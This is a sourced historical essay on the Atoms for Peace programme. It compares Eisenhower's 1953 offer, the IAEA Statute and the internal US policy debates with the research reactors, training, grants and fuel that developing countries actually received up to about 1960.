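# What Atoms for Peace promised developing countries and what they received

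## Reactors, isotopes and the agencies that shared them

Atoms for Peace was the United States programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology that followed President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Developing countries obtained reactors, fuel, training and radioactive materials through it and through parallel programmes run by other supplier states. Eisenhower had spoken of electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world", but most of the developing countries that took part received a research reactor, which generates no electricity, and few received a power plant.

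The speech also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in the United Nations system, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

### Two kinds of reactor

All reactors run on fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, releasing heat and more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. A power reactor uses the heat to raise steam, which turns a generator. A research reactor is run for its neutrons, which physicists use to probe materials, engineers to test components, and chemists to make isotopes. Cooling water carries off the unwanted heat. A research reactor is a net user of energy, according to *Research Reactors*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association,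 the industry's trade body.

Engineers rate reactors in megawatts of heat produced, MW(th), or megawatts of electricity delivered, MW(e). A typical nuclear power plant produces 3,000 MW(th) and generates 1,000 MW(e) from it, according to the IAEA. Most research reactors produce between zero and 100 MW(th), and about 220 are running in 54 countries, according to *What are Research Reactors?*, an IAEA explainer by Liou and Tang. The World Nuclear Association puts the total for all the world's research reactors at a little over 3,000 MW(th), about as much heat as one large power reactor produces.

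A research reactor needs a few kilograms of uranium, while a power reactor needs perhaps a hundred tonnes. But research reactor fuel contains a higher share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. That share is typically about 20% today, and 93% in some older reactors, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. Uranium at 93% can also be used to make bombs, so even a small reactor on a university campus came with inspections.

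A 2012 IAEA guide groups research reactors by power to estimate their staffing. The smallest, used for teaching and reactor physics experiments, need about ten people. A multipurpose reactor of up to 10 MW(th) needs a team of five for each shift and another 10 to 20 people for maintenance, or 20 to 40 in all, not counting experimenters. Reactors above 10 MW(th) need 50 or more. A power plant needs far more staff. The IAEA's indicative table for a plant with two 1,000 MW units lists 350 professional and 470 technical staff in operation, excluding administrators. The country also needs a regulator of 100 to 150 people, mostly scientists and engineers. Some posts at the plant, including shift supervisor, take five to ten years to fill with someone fully qualified.

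Prices vary widely for both research and power reactors. Jordan's 5 MW research reactor, which opened in 2016, cost $161 million, according to South Korean reports relayed by Nuclear Engineering International. At the top of the range, the University of Missouri is planning one at more than $1 billion, according to Nuclear News' *Mizzou announces contract signing for NextGen MURR project* (2025). For power reactors, the World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power* cites a 2020 international study that put construction costs at $2,157 per kilowatt in South Korea and $6,920 in Slovakia. At those rates, a 1,000 MW(e) reactor would cost $2.2 billion to $6.9 billion before interest. The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, have a combined capacity of 2,234 MW(e) and cost about $35 billion.

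According to the IAEA's guide, a research reactor's commercial income, unlike a power plant's, rarely covers more than a small fraction of its running costs. The state is also liable for fuel, waste and dismantling for what may be a hundred years. As of 2010, nearly half of the operating research reactors in the agency's database ran for the equivalent of one month or less at full power a year. One common reason the guide lists is that countries built reactors for national prestige without a clear idea of how they would use them. The opening of a reactor is therefore weak evidence that a country gained anything. But the guide also describes research reactors as a stepping stone to nuclear power for many states, since both require the same range of laws, regulators and trained people, on different scales.

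### Isotopes

Isotopes are forms of one element whose atoms differ in the number of neutrons. Some, called radioisotopes, are unstable and give off radiation as they decay. The usual way to make a radioisotope is to put a stable material in a reactor and let its nuclei absorb neutrons. Yttrium-89, for instance, becomes yttrium-90, which doctors use to treat liver cancer.

The most widely used isotope in nuclear medicine is technetium-99m, a tracer that shows up in body scans. Its half-life, the time in which half of it decays, is six hours, which is far too short for shipping. Producers irradiate uranium for about a week, extract molybdenum-99 (half-life 66 hours) and send that to hospitals in a lead container, where it decays into technetium that staff wash out with saline as they need it. The molybdenum loses 22% of its radioactivity every day, according to the World Nuclear Association,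 so a hospital far from any producer depends on regular flights. This is one valid argument for a domestic reactor. Liou and Tang report that research reactors supply the isotopes for 85% of nuclear medicine procedures.

Other isotopes last long enough to be shipped abroad, so a country can benefit from them without having its own reactor. Clinics use cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about five years, to treat tumours, and factories use it to sterilise medical supplies. Industrial inspectors photograph welds with radiation from iridium-192. Agronomists label fertiliser with isotopes to see how much of it a crop takes up, plant breeders irradiate seed to produce new varieties, and pest controllers sterilise male insects with radiation and release them to mate without producing offspring.

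### What decides the price of nuclear electricity

Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to fuel. The standard measure of what their electricity costs is the levelised cost of electricity, which is a plant's total lifetime cost, including interest, divided by all the electricity it sends out. Capital accounts for at least 60% of that figure, according to the World Nuclear Association. Besides the builder's price, capital's share depends heavily on the interest rate, the construction time, and the capacity factor, which is the plant's output as a percentage of what it would produce if it always ran at full power.

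The arithmetic is short. Let C be the "overnight" cost, the price per kilowatt if the plant went up in a night and nobody had to borrow. Let r be the interest rate, T the years of construction, n the years of repayment and f the capacity factor. If the owner pays the builders in equal sums at the end of each year, the debt on opening day is C × [(1 + r)^T − 1] / (rT). Equal yearly instalments then come to r / [1 − (1 + r)^−n] of that debt. One kilowatt running all year makes 8.76 megawatt-hours (MWh), so each MWh has to carry the yearly instalment divided by 8.76 × f. Take a plant at $4,000 per kilowatt, with 40 years to repay:

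| Interest rate | Construction time | Capacity factor | Capital cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 years | 85% | $25 |
| 10% | 6 years | 85% | $71 |
| 10% | 12 years | 85% | $98 |
| 10% | 12 years | 50% | $166 |

Every row describes the same machine at the same builder's price. At 3% interest, the six-year delay would have added only about $2. Fuel costs less than $5 per MWh, based on the World Nuclear Association's estimate from 2021 prices.

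Published estimates show the same pattern. In the 2020 study by the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency, nuclear power was the cheapest option everywhere at a 3% discount rate, roughly level with coal at 7%, and more expensive than both coal and gas at 10%. Those comparisons include a charge on fossil fuels of $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide. No government considering a first reactor in 1960 or 1980 faced such a charge, so coal would have looked even better. Power Magazine's *Financing the Nuclear Renaissance* reports a similar example from the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Effective Frameworks and Strategies for Financing Nuclear New Build* (2024), in which finance made up two-thirds of the cost of nuclear electricity when capital cost 9%, and less than one-third when it cost 3%.

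A government that lenders distrust therefore pays more for a reactor than a rich government does, even for identical equipment. If its grid is small, it also has fewer reactors to choose from, because a small grid cannot absorb a large unit. It cannot easily turn to development banks either. A single nuclear project typically needs more money than the eight largest of them together lend for energy in a year, according to the IEA's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025), and a large reactor may not break even until 20 to 30 years after the project starts. Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, told an industry conference that nuclear plants in most countries finish on average eight years late and at more than 2.5 times the first estimate, as Power Technology reported. Once a plant is open, its finances depend on its capacity factor, because it owes the same loan instalments when it stands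 idle for lack of a spare part as when it runs. The world average capacity factor was 83.7% in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026).

Low fuel costs could still make nuclear power look very attractive. After the oil price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a 1975 article for the IAEA, put nuclear fuel at no more than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. They calculated that for units of about 1,000 MW, the saving would repay the extra construction cost within three to four years. They added that many developing countries were so short of foreign currency that they had to postpone otherwise highly profitable projects.

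### Two channels of sharing

Developing countries have obtained nuclear goods by two routes. One is a bilateral agreement with a supplier state, which permits the export of a reactor or its fuel and sometimes provides a grant or loan. In return, the recipient typically agrees to use the goods peacefully, allow inspections, and get the supplier's consent before transferring the material elsewhere. Jordan got its reactor this way. A South Korean consortium won the contract in 2009, and South Korea lent $70 million on easy terms towards a project then priced at $130 million, according to World Nuclear News' *All systems go for Jordan's first nuclear reactor* (2010). NucNet reported that the reactor has a staff of 80 and is to train 100 students a year.

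The other route runs through the IAEA. A member state proposes a project, and the agency supplies experts, training and equipment, which it calls technical cooperation (earlier, technical assistance). Governments fund most of this through voluntary contributions. David Fischer writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the help has involved power technology in "relatively few cases". Far more often it has meant small projects with isotopes and radiation, whose scale depended on the money available and on how much the recipient could absorb. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's Statute and worked there until 1981, and the book is the agency's own anniversary history, so he had little reason to play down its work. He adds that by 1958 politics had made it impracticable for the agency to begin some of the main tasks in the Statute. The large items went through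 the bilateral channel, where the supplier chose its partners.

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) later set terms for both channels. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which agree to pursue disarmament negotiations, and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for cooperation in its use, but members still dispute what the article means.

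### Who counts as developing, and what counts as a promise

Totals for "developing countries" can mislead badly because the list keeps changing. Goodman and Krymm excluded members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, and all states with centrally planned economies. So in 1975 South Korea counted as developing, but Turkey, an OECD member, did not. Eastern Europe was a separate group, and mainland China was omitted for lack of data. Half a century later, the IEA counts 13 emerging and developing countries with working reactors. They include Ukraine, whose fleet is a legacy of Soviet planning, but not South Korea, which is now classed as an advanced economy.

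A single country can dominate the totals for developing countries. Of the 63 reactors under construction at the end of 2024, three-quarters (about 47) were in emerging economies, but half of the 63 were in China. Without China, the emerging economies' total falls to about 16. India appears on nearly every list but built most of its reactors itself, and Taiwan, which lost its United Nations seat in 1971, is missing from many official lists. Safe comparisons require using "developing country" as each source defined it at the time, stating whether India, China, South Korea, Taiwan or Eastern Europe is included wherever that affects the conclusion, and not inferring trends from totals based on different lists.

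"Promise" needs similar care, since writers use it for forecasts, offers and binding commitments, which create very different claims. A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen. Goodman and Krymm, for example, expected nuclear capacity in developing countries to grow from 2,000 MW(e) in 1975 to 360,000 MW(e) in 2000. Their forecast obliged no one to supply those reactors, so it was at worst wrong or careless. An offer is a statement of what the speaker will supply if the other side accepts and meets the conditions. It may lapse, or cost more than the other side can pay. A binding commitment obliges a named party to deliver, and failure to deliver is a breach.

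Jordan's reactor, though a small project, involved an offer, a commitment and a forecast. Jordan was free to turn down the consortium's bid. South Korea committed itself by signing the loan agreement. The forecast was the $130 million price, which proved about $31 million too low.

A forecast is hard to distinguish from a promise when the forecaster is also a promoter. Goodman and Krymm took their figures for developing countries from a market survey by the IAEA, whose job was to spread nuclear energy. A minister who read the figure of 360,000 MW(e) under the agency's name could understandably have taken it as an offer. Article IV of the NPT is ambiguous too, because it legally binds the parties but doesn't specify a reactor, a sum of money or a date.

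## What the United States and its partners promised, 1953 to 1958

### The speech of 8 December 1953

Most of Eisenhower's address to the UN General Assembly concerned weapons. He described the growth of the American stockpile, told delegates that the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and warned that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually learn the secret. He discussed electricity late in the speech, in two short passages. The full text is in the Eisenhower Library's *“Atoms for Peace” Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953).

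In the first passage, Eisenhower said that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" and that the capability was "already proved". This was true in a narrow sense, since an experimental American reactor had generated a little electricity in 1951. But at the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain were only starting work on their first nuclear power plants, and Fischer judges Eisenhower too optimistic about how soon nuclear power would come into use. Eisenhower's next sentence was more careful, predicting that the capability would rapidly turn into "universal, efficient, and economic usage" if the world's scientists and engineers had enough fissionable material to work with. He did not call the electricity cheap anywhere in the speech.

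In the second passage he proposed a "bank" of nuclear material. The governments "principally involved" would give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The Soviet Union had to be one of them. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to peaceful uses. Experts would apply atomic energy to agriculture and medicine, and a "special purpose" would be to supply abundant electricity to power-starved areas.

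Eisenhower made a qualified offer. Governments would contribute only as far as "elementary prudence" allowed, and the first contributions would be "small in quantity". Congress would have to approve any plan, and Eisenhower listed four things a plan would have to do before he submitted it: support research into peaceful uses, begin to shrink the destructive power of the stockpiles, show that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than armaments, and open a new channel for talks. Supplying electricity to poor countries was not one of the four. The only thing he said the United States "pledges" was its determination to solve the "fearful atomic dilemma".

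Eisenhower offered fuel and expertise but did not say who would pay for power stations. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the station, so even with free fuel, recipients would have had to pay most of the cost themselves.

Eisenhower designed the bank this way as an arms control measure. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, chaired a disarmament panel that reported in January 1953, according to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021). The panel warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy a hundred American cities, according to *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (Sokolski, 2024). Eisenhower hoped to draw enough material from the Soviet stockpile that Moscow could never strike a knockout blow. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), doubted that the contributions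 would ever be large enough to matter, and Oppenheimer thought the link to disarmament was illusory.

The doubts that Sokolski reports from these two men were about disarmament, not the price of electricity, though writers sometimes cite the men as early sceptics of Atoms for Peace in general. He also says that Eisenhower and his advisers suspected nuclear power might not pay for a decade or more. Sokolski is a committed critic of reactor exports and cites no document for this claim, but the minutes of a 1955 White House meeting, described below, partly support it.

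India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, responded to the proposal in parliament on 10 May 1954. In the speech, which the Indian outlet ThePrint has republished as *Atomic energy can be used for peaceful purposes, to the immense advantage* (1954), he said peaceful atomic energy was "far more important to the under-developed countries" than to the developed ones. But he objected to giving any outside authority control of raw uranium and mines, according to the text kept by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN.

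### Where "cheap" came from

In September 1954 Strauss told American science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same sentence he predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel and much longer lives. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the remark and the long argument over it in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*.

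Strauss did not name the source of this electricity. His defenders, including the Atomic Industrial Forum in a 1980 article, hold that he meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which the AEC was studying in secret. The evidence that he meant fission is much stronger. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion claim, and both the staff suggestions for the speech and the rest of what Strauss said dealt with ordinary fission reactors. A few days later, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked him about the phrase and about "commercial power from atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he replied that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

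Strauss presented this as a personal forecast, telling the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions but that "as a person" he would. The distinction was hard to maintain because his agency existed partly to promote the technology. American utilities did not believe him. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill.

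Other politicians linked atomic energy to electricity for poor countries, which Strauss did not mention in the passage. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union were first to bring the benefits of atomic energy to the "power-starved nations" of Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". In Britain, Winston Churchill called atomic energy "a perennial fountain of world prosperity". Fischer quotes both men to illustrate the mood of the time.

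That mood peaked in Geneva in August 1955, at a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy that the United States had proposed. About 1,500 delegates attended and presented more than 1,000 papers. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, presided. He predicted that within two decades scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy, which would solve the world's energy problems "for ever". Time's *Science* page reported that his talk stirred the conference more than any other in its first week. By 1975, however, nobody had built a fusion power plant.

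Bhabha also made a more practical case in a paper on India's own needs. He said India got much of its energy from burning wood and farm waste, and that its entire hydroelectric potential would yield only about a seventh of the energy it got from burning cattle dung. Other resources could not support an American standard of living, according to *India's Power*, a press report from Geneva. Bhabha's argument concerned how much energy India would need and did not show that the country could afford to get it from reactors.

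The conference did deliver information. By the time it closed, almost all the secrets of civilian nuclear technology were public, Fischer writes in *Looking back*, a 1987 article for the IAEA's magazine. A secret 1957 progress report by the State Department and AEC ranked the conference as the greatest concrete accomplishment of Atoms for Peace so far. However, the published designs were most useful to countries that already had engineers to use them.

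### What officials told one another

On 10 February 1955 Eisenhower discussed atomic power abroad with his National Security Council, the senior officials with whom presidents settle foreign and defence policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the discussion. The draft policy before them, NSC 5507, treated building large power reactors abroad only as a subject for continuing study.

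This alarmed the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. For over a year, he said, the United States had presented atomic power as a great boon that it was about to give the world. If the proposal turned out to be "a dud and a bluff", the country would be in a very serious position. Dulles asked Strauss whether the United States would build power reactors in advanced countries such as Belgium, Britain and Canada. Strauss answered that those countries would build them with their own money and American advice.

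Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, then called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to poorer countries whose technology was not advanced enough to use it. He also pointed out that most reactors the United States built abroad would need an American subsidy. By then, a senior official evidently understood the promise to mean cheap power, although Eisenhower had never used the word "cheap" at the United Nations.

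Eisenhower was not persuaded. He said that foreign staff could train while the plant was being built, and that reactors that were uneconomic in the United States might be economic in the Andes. Training during construction would have solved only part of the staffing problem, because senior operating posts take a long time to fill. His only evidence on price was that coal sold for $62 a ton in Paris, which was of little use in judging costs in Peru or Bolivia. The Council then asked Strauss for a report comparing the cost of reactors with that of conventional power in selected foreign countries, 14 months after Eisenhower had forecast "economic usage" to the world.

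Eisenhower seems to have believed the forecast, and the minutes do not support the view that he knowingly offered something worthless. He said he had made technicians check every line of his speeches to avoid false optimism, and he argued with the doubters in private. But he also said that the world situation justified "sticking out your neck a bit", and he seems to have accepted some risk that the forecast was wrong because of what he hoped to gain politically.

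The following month he approved NSC 5507/2, a policy that set out those political gains. The State Department and AEC later listed its objectives as keeping American leadership in atomic energy, promoting its development in friendly countries as fast as possible, strengthening the cohesion of the "free world", forestalling Soviet success in the field, securing access to uranium, and preventing diversion to weapons. Officials were to favour power projects that offered "political and psychological advantages". The policy assumed that other countries would complete only a few large reactors before 1960.

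Atoms for Peace was also meant to make nuclear weapons easier for the public to accept. A Pentagon official predicted in 1953 that people would accept the bomb far more readily if atomic energy also served constructive ends, according to *‘Atoms for Peace’ Was Never All That Peaceful* (Song, 2023). In 1957 the State Department and AEC told the Council that the programme had made the American position on weapons and testing more acceptable abroad. The same officials listed electricity, medicine and help for agriculture as a basic purpose of the programme, alongside its political advantages, and the United States changed its law in 1954 to permit nuclear exports. Song's conclusion that Eisenhower's speech was a public relations exercise in support of a larger arsenal leaves out these constructive aims. Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) is more accurate in describing the programme as partly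 propaganda but "more than mere words".

Some of the doubts were public. In the spring of 1955 Morehead Patterson, the American negotiator on the new agency, told an industry meeting that atomic power was most needed in the areas with the least industrial and technical development, and Time's *THE ATOM* called this the main limit on its spread. Patterson said the American programme for 1955 consisted mainly of spreading information and building technical skill. In 1956, Time reported, an engineer at Sylvania Electric Products warned that there were not yet any materials able to withstand conditions inside a high-output power reactor. That June Strauss criticised proposals in Congress for a large government-financed building programme. The N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported him as saying it would be foolish to build atomic power stations merely to beat the Soviet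 Union in a "kilowatt race". In September he opened the conference on the IAEA's Statute by telling delegates that "peoples of many lands" looked to them with hope.

### How the offer narrowed

The fuel bank was the first part of the offer to be largely abandoned. The Soviet government at first dismissed the idea, and in November 1954 the American ambassador to the UN told the General Assembly that the agency might do better to act as a clearing house, passing requests to suppliers without holding any material itself. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the negotiations, and the United States moved back towards a bank. The drafters wrote the powers needed to run one into the Statute. But many members of Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, so that they could choose the recipients, and most material was supplied that way.

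The pledges were also very uneven. In October 1956 the United States promised the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, on terms to be agreed, and said it would match whatever other members supplied before July 1960. Britain promised 20 kg and the Soviet Union 50 kg. Complete fission of one kilogram releases about 23 million kilowatt-hours of heat. If a plant turned 30% of that into electricity, the British and Soviet uranium together would have run a 100 MW(e) station for less than seven months, and the American uranium would have run it for about 39 years. Real reactors leave some uranium-235 unburned, so the true periods would be shorter. The American pledge was firm in quantity but not in price, and it was useful only to a country that had a reactor.

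By 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material. The United States had already cut its price for uranium enriched to 20% from $25 a gram in August 1955 to about $16 in November 1956. Eisenhower had assumed that fissionable material was scarce and that lack of access to it was holding nuclear power back. Fischer writes that competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency would have had few customers for stores of nuclear material even if it had held any.

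American policy towards poor countries changed over the same period. In their progress report covering August 1956 to February 1957, the State Department and AEC noted that developing countries had at first tended to see atomic energy as an immediate opportunity for a richer and healthier life. They also wrote, too generously, that American representatives had "for the most part" been alert to the danger of overselling it. The effort in those countries now centred on training, research facilities, and the use of isotopes in medicine and agriculture, and electric power was expected to take much longer.

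Funding followed the same priorities. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. By early 1957 the government had budgeted no grants for power reactors abroad. Loans were available from the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, but nobody had applied for one. The United States had power reactor agreements with eight countries, none of them poor: Britain, Canada, Belgium, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia, France and Norway. It was discussing agreements with others, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and Thailand. American-owned companies had placed private contracts for three reactors in Latin America, but those projects still lacked the government agreements they needed.

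Western Europe received a serious offer of nuclear power. In August 1958 Congress approved a joint programme with the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), a body of six countries including France and West Germany. The United States would supply enriched fuel, guarantee how long the fuel would last and provide a market for the plutonium the reactors produced. According to the State Department, the programme aimed to install about 1,000 MW(e) by 1963. Poor countries had no comparable package, although the speech had singled them out. At the next stage of the programme, the State Department reported that a coal surplus and new energy discoveries had made nuclear power less urgent even in Europe.

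The new agency began with similarly modest plans. Its Preparatory Commission of 18 governments drew up the programme for 1958 and assumed that isotopes in medicine and agriculture would at first provide most of the agency's technical work. The commission proposed a regular budget of $3,465,000 and a target of $250,000 in voluntary contributions for fellowships. The United Nations held a second Geneva conference in 1958 while the agency, in Fischer's words, "looked on". Bhabha, who had forecast fusion power at the first conference, gave a paper at the second on a research reactor India was building with Canadian help.

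### What the Statute committed members to

Britain presented the first draft of the IAEA's Statute in December 1954, and the United States responded with a revised one. Eight governments, none from a poor country, then negotiated from the revised draft: the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The United States sent the resulting draft to other governments in August 1955. India and Brazil joined the negotiations in February 1956, along with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, and 81 nations approved the final text that October.

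Under Article II, the agency aims to speed up and increase atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" throughout the world. Article III.A.2 authorises it to provide materials, services, equipment and facilities for research and practical uses, including electric power, "with due consideration for the needs of the under-developed areas of the world". Under Article XI.E, the agency's board must consider the "special needs" of those areas before approving a project.

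These duties fall on the agency and require it only to consider countries' needs. Fischer explains that joining placed only one legal obligation on a member state, to pay its share of the running costs. No member had to supply a reactor, sell fuel through the agency or lend money. Brazil won a clause allowing the agency to help countries find finance for their projects, but under the same article the agency takes no financial responsibility for them. A poor country that applied for a power plant and failed to get one could complain that the board had ignored its needs, but not that anyone had broken a promise to build it.

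### What a recipient could reasonably have expected

A minister in a poor country in 1954 had good reason to expect a power plant within perhaps ten or fifteen years, on generous terms. President Eisenhower had said that the technology was proved, that supplying power-starved areas was a special purpose of his plan, and that the United States would be a "not unreasonable or ungenerous associate". Few poor countries had engineers who could check these claims, and the information they needed was still largely secret. Eisenhower's speech included conditions, but a reader needed to know a good deal about reactors to see that fuel was the smaller part of the problem.

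From the middle of 1955 that expectation was harder to justify. The Geneva papers were public, Patterson had said that the current programme was mostly information and training, and any government could ask Washington who would pay for a power reactor. But outsiders could not know how strongly some American officials doubted the idea. If Cutler's warning about cheap power had been public, ministers planning their electricity supply around a reactor would have had reason to reconsider. The United States had made them no binding commitment to supply a power plant, so it had broken none by 1958. It can fairly be faulted for letting people go on treating an optimistic forecast as its offer while its own policy moved in another direction.

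By the IAEA's first General Conference, in October 1957, a new member from a poor country could count on much less. It had to pay a share of the agency's budget and could apply for a fellowship. The conference also recommended that the board give priority to work that benefited developing countries, but did not specify how much money this would bring.

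## Research reactors and training, 1955 to 1970

A year after Eisenhower's speech, the IAEA existed only as a draft statute, so the United States began its own interim programme. The *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program* (1954) says the programme included a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, extra courses at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and help for friendly countries that wanted to build research reactors, including the enriched uranium to run them. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, the National Security Council had recommended small reactors and specified that their fuel should not be of weapons quality.

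Congress and others in the administration also pressed the AEC to develop a small power reactor for export, but its chairman, Strauss, resisted. Compared with research reactors, power reactors were "not simple machines", and he feared for American prestige if one supplied to a country such as Spain blew up and killed thousands because its operators had too little training. The NRC recounts this dispute in *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's International Assistance Program*, its history of American nuclear aid. A small research reactor carried far less of that risk and cost far less.

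### The American package

A recipient first signed an agreement for cooperation with Washington. A research agreement let the AEC supply information and fuel for a research reactor, while a power station required a broader power agreement. Both kinds came with American inspections. By 1960 these covered 62 facilities in 23 countries, according to the State Department and AEC progress report that James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. The AEC also provided a technical library of unclassified reports, and by 1957 American technical missions had visited 58 countries to discuss their plans.

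The grant scheme that put Eisenhower's June 1955 offer into practice began in 1956. According to *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, each grant covered half the cost of the reactor project or $350,000, whichever was less. Costs above $700,000 therefore did not increase the grant.

The AEC paid its grants only after the reactors were complete. It committed $350,000 to Israel on 2 May 1958, and the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 16 June 1960. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg handed over the cheque after Israel had obtained a certificate of completion, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *U.S. Government Presents Israel with $350,000 for Atomic Energy Reactor*. So a recipient had to find or borrow the full price first and recover part of it later. By October 1960 the United States had committed 22 grants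 and paid six.

The AEC leased out the enriched uranium for a fee. In 1967, the peak year, it had $68 million worth of material on lease abroad and collected about 4.7% of that value in charges. Over the life of the scheme, up to mid-1974, it waived little more than 1% of what lessees owed. Most users evidently paid for the uranium, although the NRC describes American fuel terms as subsidies and may be right about the price. The United States also gave away small amounts of enriched uranium and plutonium through the IAEA. By GAO's figures, these gifts came to $713,100 between 1960 and 1974, including $49,700 for the Philippines, $35,800 for the Congo (listed as Zaire) and $900 for South Vietnam.

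Training reached more specialists than any other part of the package. By June 1959 the AEC had opened ten courses or training arrangements to foreigners, with 424 places in all. Subjects ranged from handling isotopes to supervising a reactor and prospecting for uranium. The previous year's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that some 1,021 foreigners had taken such courses and that the AEC had helped arrange individual programmes for over 800. By October 1960 about 2,500 foreigners had trained in the United States. That year the AEC turned the Argonne school into an institute for more advanced study and dropped the basic courses, which it said students could now take elsewhere.

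Latin Americans could study in Spanish at a centre in Puerto Rico. Of its first 182 students, 42 came from Latin American countries, mostly for short courses. Only two students completed the full-length course in nuclear technology in 1958–59, and eight were taking it the following year. From 1962 the AEC took in foreign "assignees" for on-the-job training, and its national laboratories ran "sister laboratory" programmes with Turkey, Thailand, South Korea and Colombia.

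### Who received the reactors

Turkey's agreement with the United States was the first to take effect, on 10 June 1955. By 11 August another 17 countries had agreements that were still in force four years later. In mid-1959 the United States had 43 agreements with 41 countries and West Berlin, and South Vietnam's took effect the day after that count. The total fell to 41 agreements with 39 countries by October 1960, partly because the United States let its agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan lapse to steer those countries towards the IAEA. GAO counted agreements covering 29 countries at the end of 1974.

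On 1 July 1959, 42 countries had agreements, and 21 of them were developing countries if the term covers Latin America, Turkey, and Asia without Japan and Israel. Four of the 21 had signed power agreements, but none of these were in force. South Africa was the only African country with an agreement of any kind.

Of the first 19 grants, made up to June 1959, 13 went to richer countries and six to developing ones: Brazil, Venezuela, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and South Vietnam. Turkey, Pakistan, Argentina, Colombia, Indonesia and Iran received grants between then and 1962, when the last awards brought the total to 26. No African country received a grant. The 12 developing countries' reactors had a combined power of about 24 MW(th), less than the 30 MW(th) of the reactor for which Sweden received a grant.

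Because of the $350,000 ceiling, the grant's value to a recipient depended heavily on what it was building. Lay's 1959 list includes these cases, with Belgium for comparison:

| Country | Agreement took effect | Reactor power | Estimated project cost | Grant as share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam | July 1959 | 0.1 MW(th) | $0.75 million | 47% |
| Thailand | March 1956 | 1 MW(th) | $0.82 million | 43% |
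| Taiwan | July 1955 | 1 MW(th) | $1.0 million | 35% |
| Brazil | August 1955 | 5 MW(th) | $1.3 million | 27% |
| Venezuela | July 1955 | 3 MW(th) | $5.0 million | 7% |
| Belgium | July 1955 | 25 MW(th) | $10.0 million | 4% |

A government that chose the smallest reactor saved little money and got far fewer neutrons. Colombia received the full $350,000 for a 10-kilowatt reactor, so under the half-cost rule its project must have cost at least $700,000. That was almost as much as South Vietnam's reactor, which was ten times as powerful.

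The reactor grants cost the United States $8.95 million in total. In 1963 its aid agency lent India $71.8 million, eight times as much, for a single power station at Tarapur. The NRC claims that no nation had ever "so zealously given away its technical and scientific capital". This is a fair description of the information and training, but the reactor grants were small by the standards of power station finance. Some of the money also went back to American companies, which were the listed manufacturers for 17 of the first 19 grant projects.

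### Soviet, British and Canadian help

The Soviet Union announced a programme for its allies in 1955. By 1959 it had supplied 2 MW(th) reactors to Romania, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland and Hungary, and one of 6.5 to 10 MW(th) to China. These figures come from Lay's 1959 report, which was written by a rival of the Soviet Union with no reason to exaggerate its generosity. Outside the bloc, the Soviet Union had helped Yugoslavia build a reactor, provided one to Egypt, and offered technical assistance to at least 14 other countries, including Indonesia, Iran, Burma and Iraq. Iraq hoped to get its reactor as a gift.

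Soviet officials advertised their terms as having "no strings attached", meaning no inspections. That appealed to governments that regarded American safeguards as an intrusion. The American offer looks better on training. The Soviet Union nominated universities and institutes for trainees sent by the IAEA, but none was directly connected with its atomic energy programme, according to the same report. The AEC had about 900 foreigners learning on the job at its own facilities in the year to June 1960.

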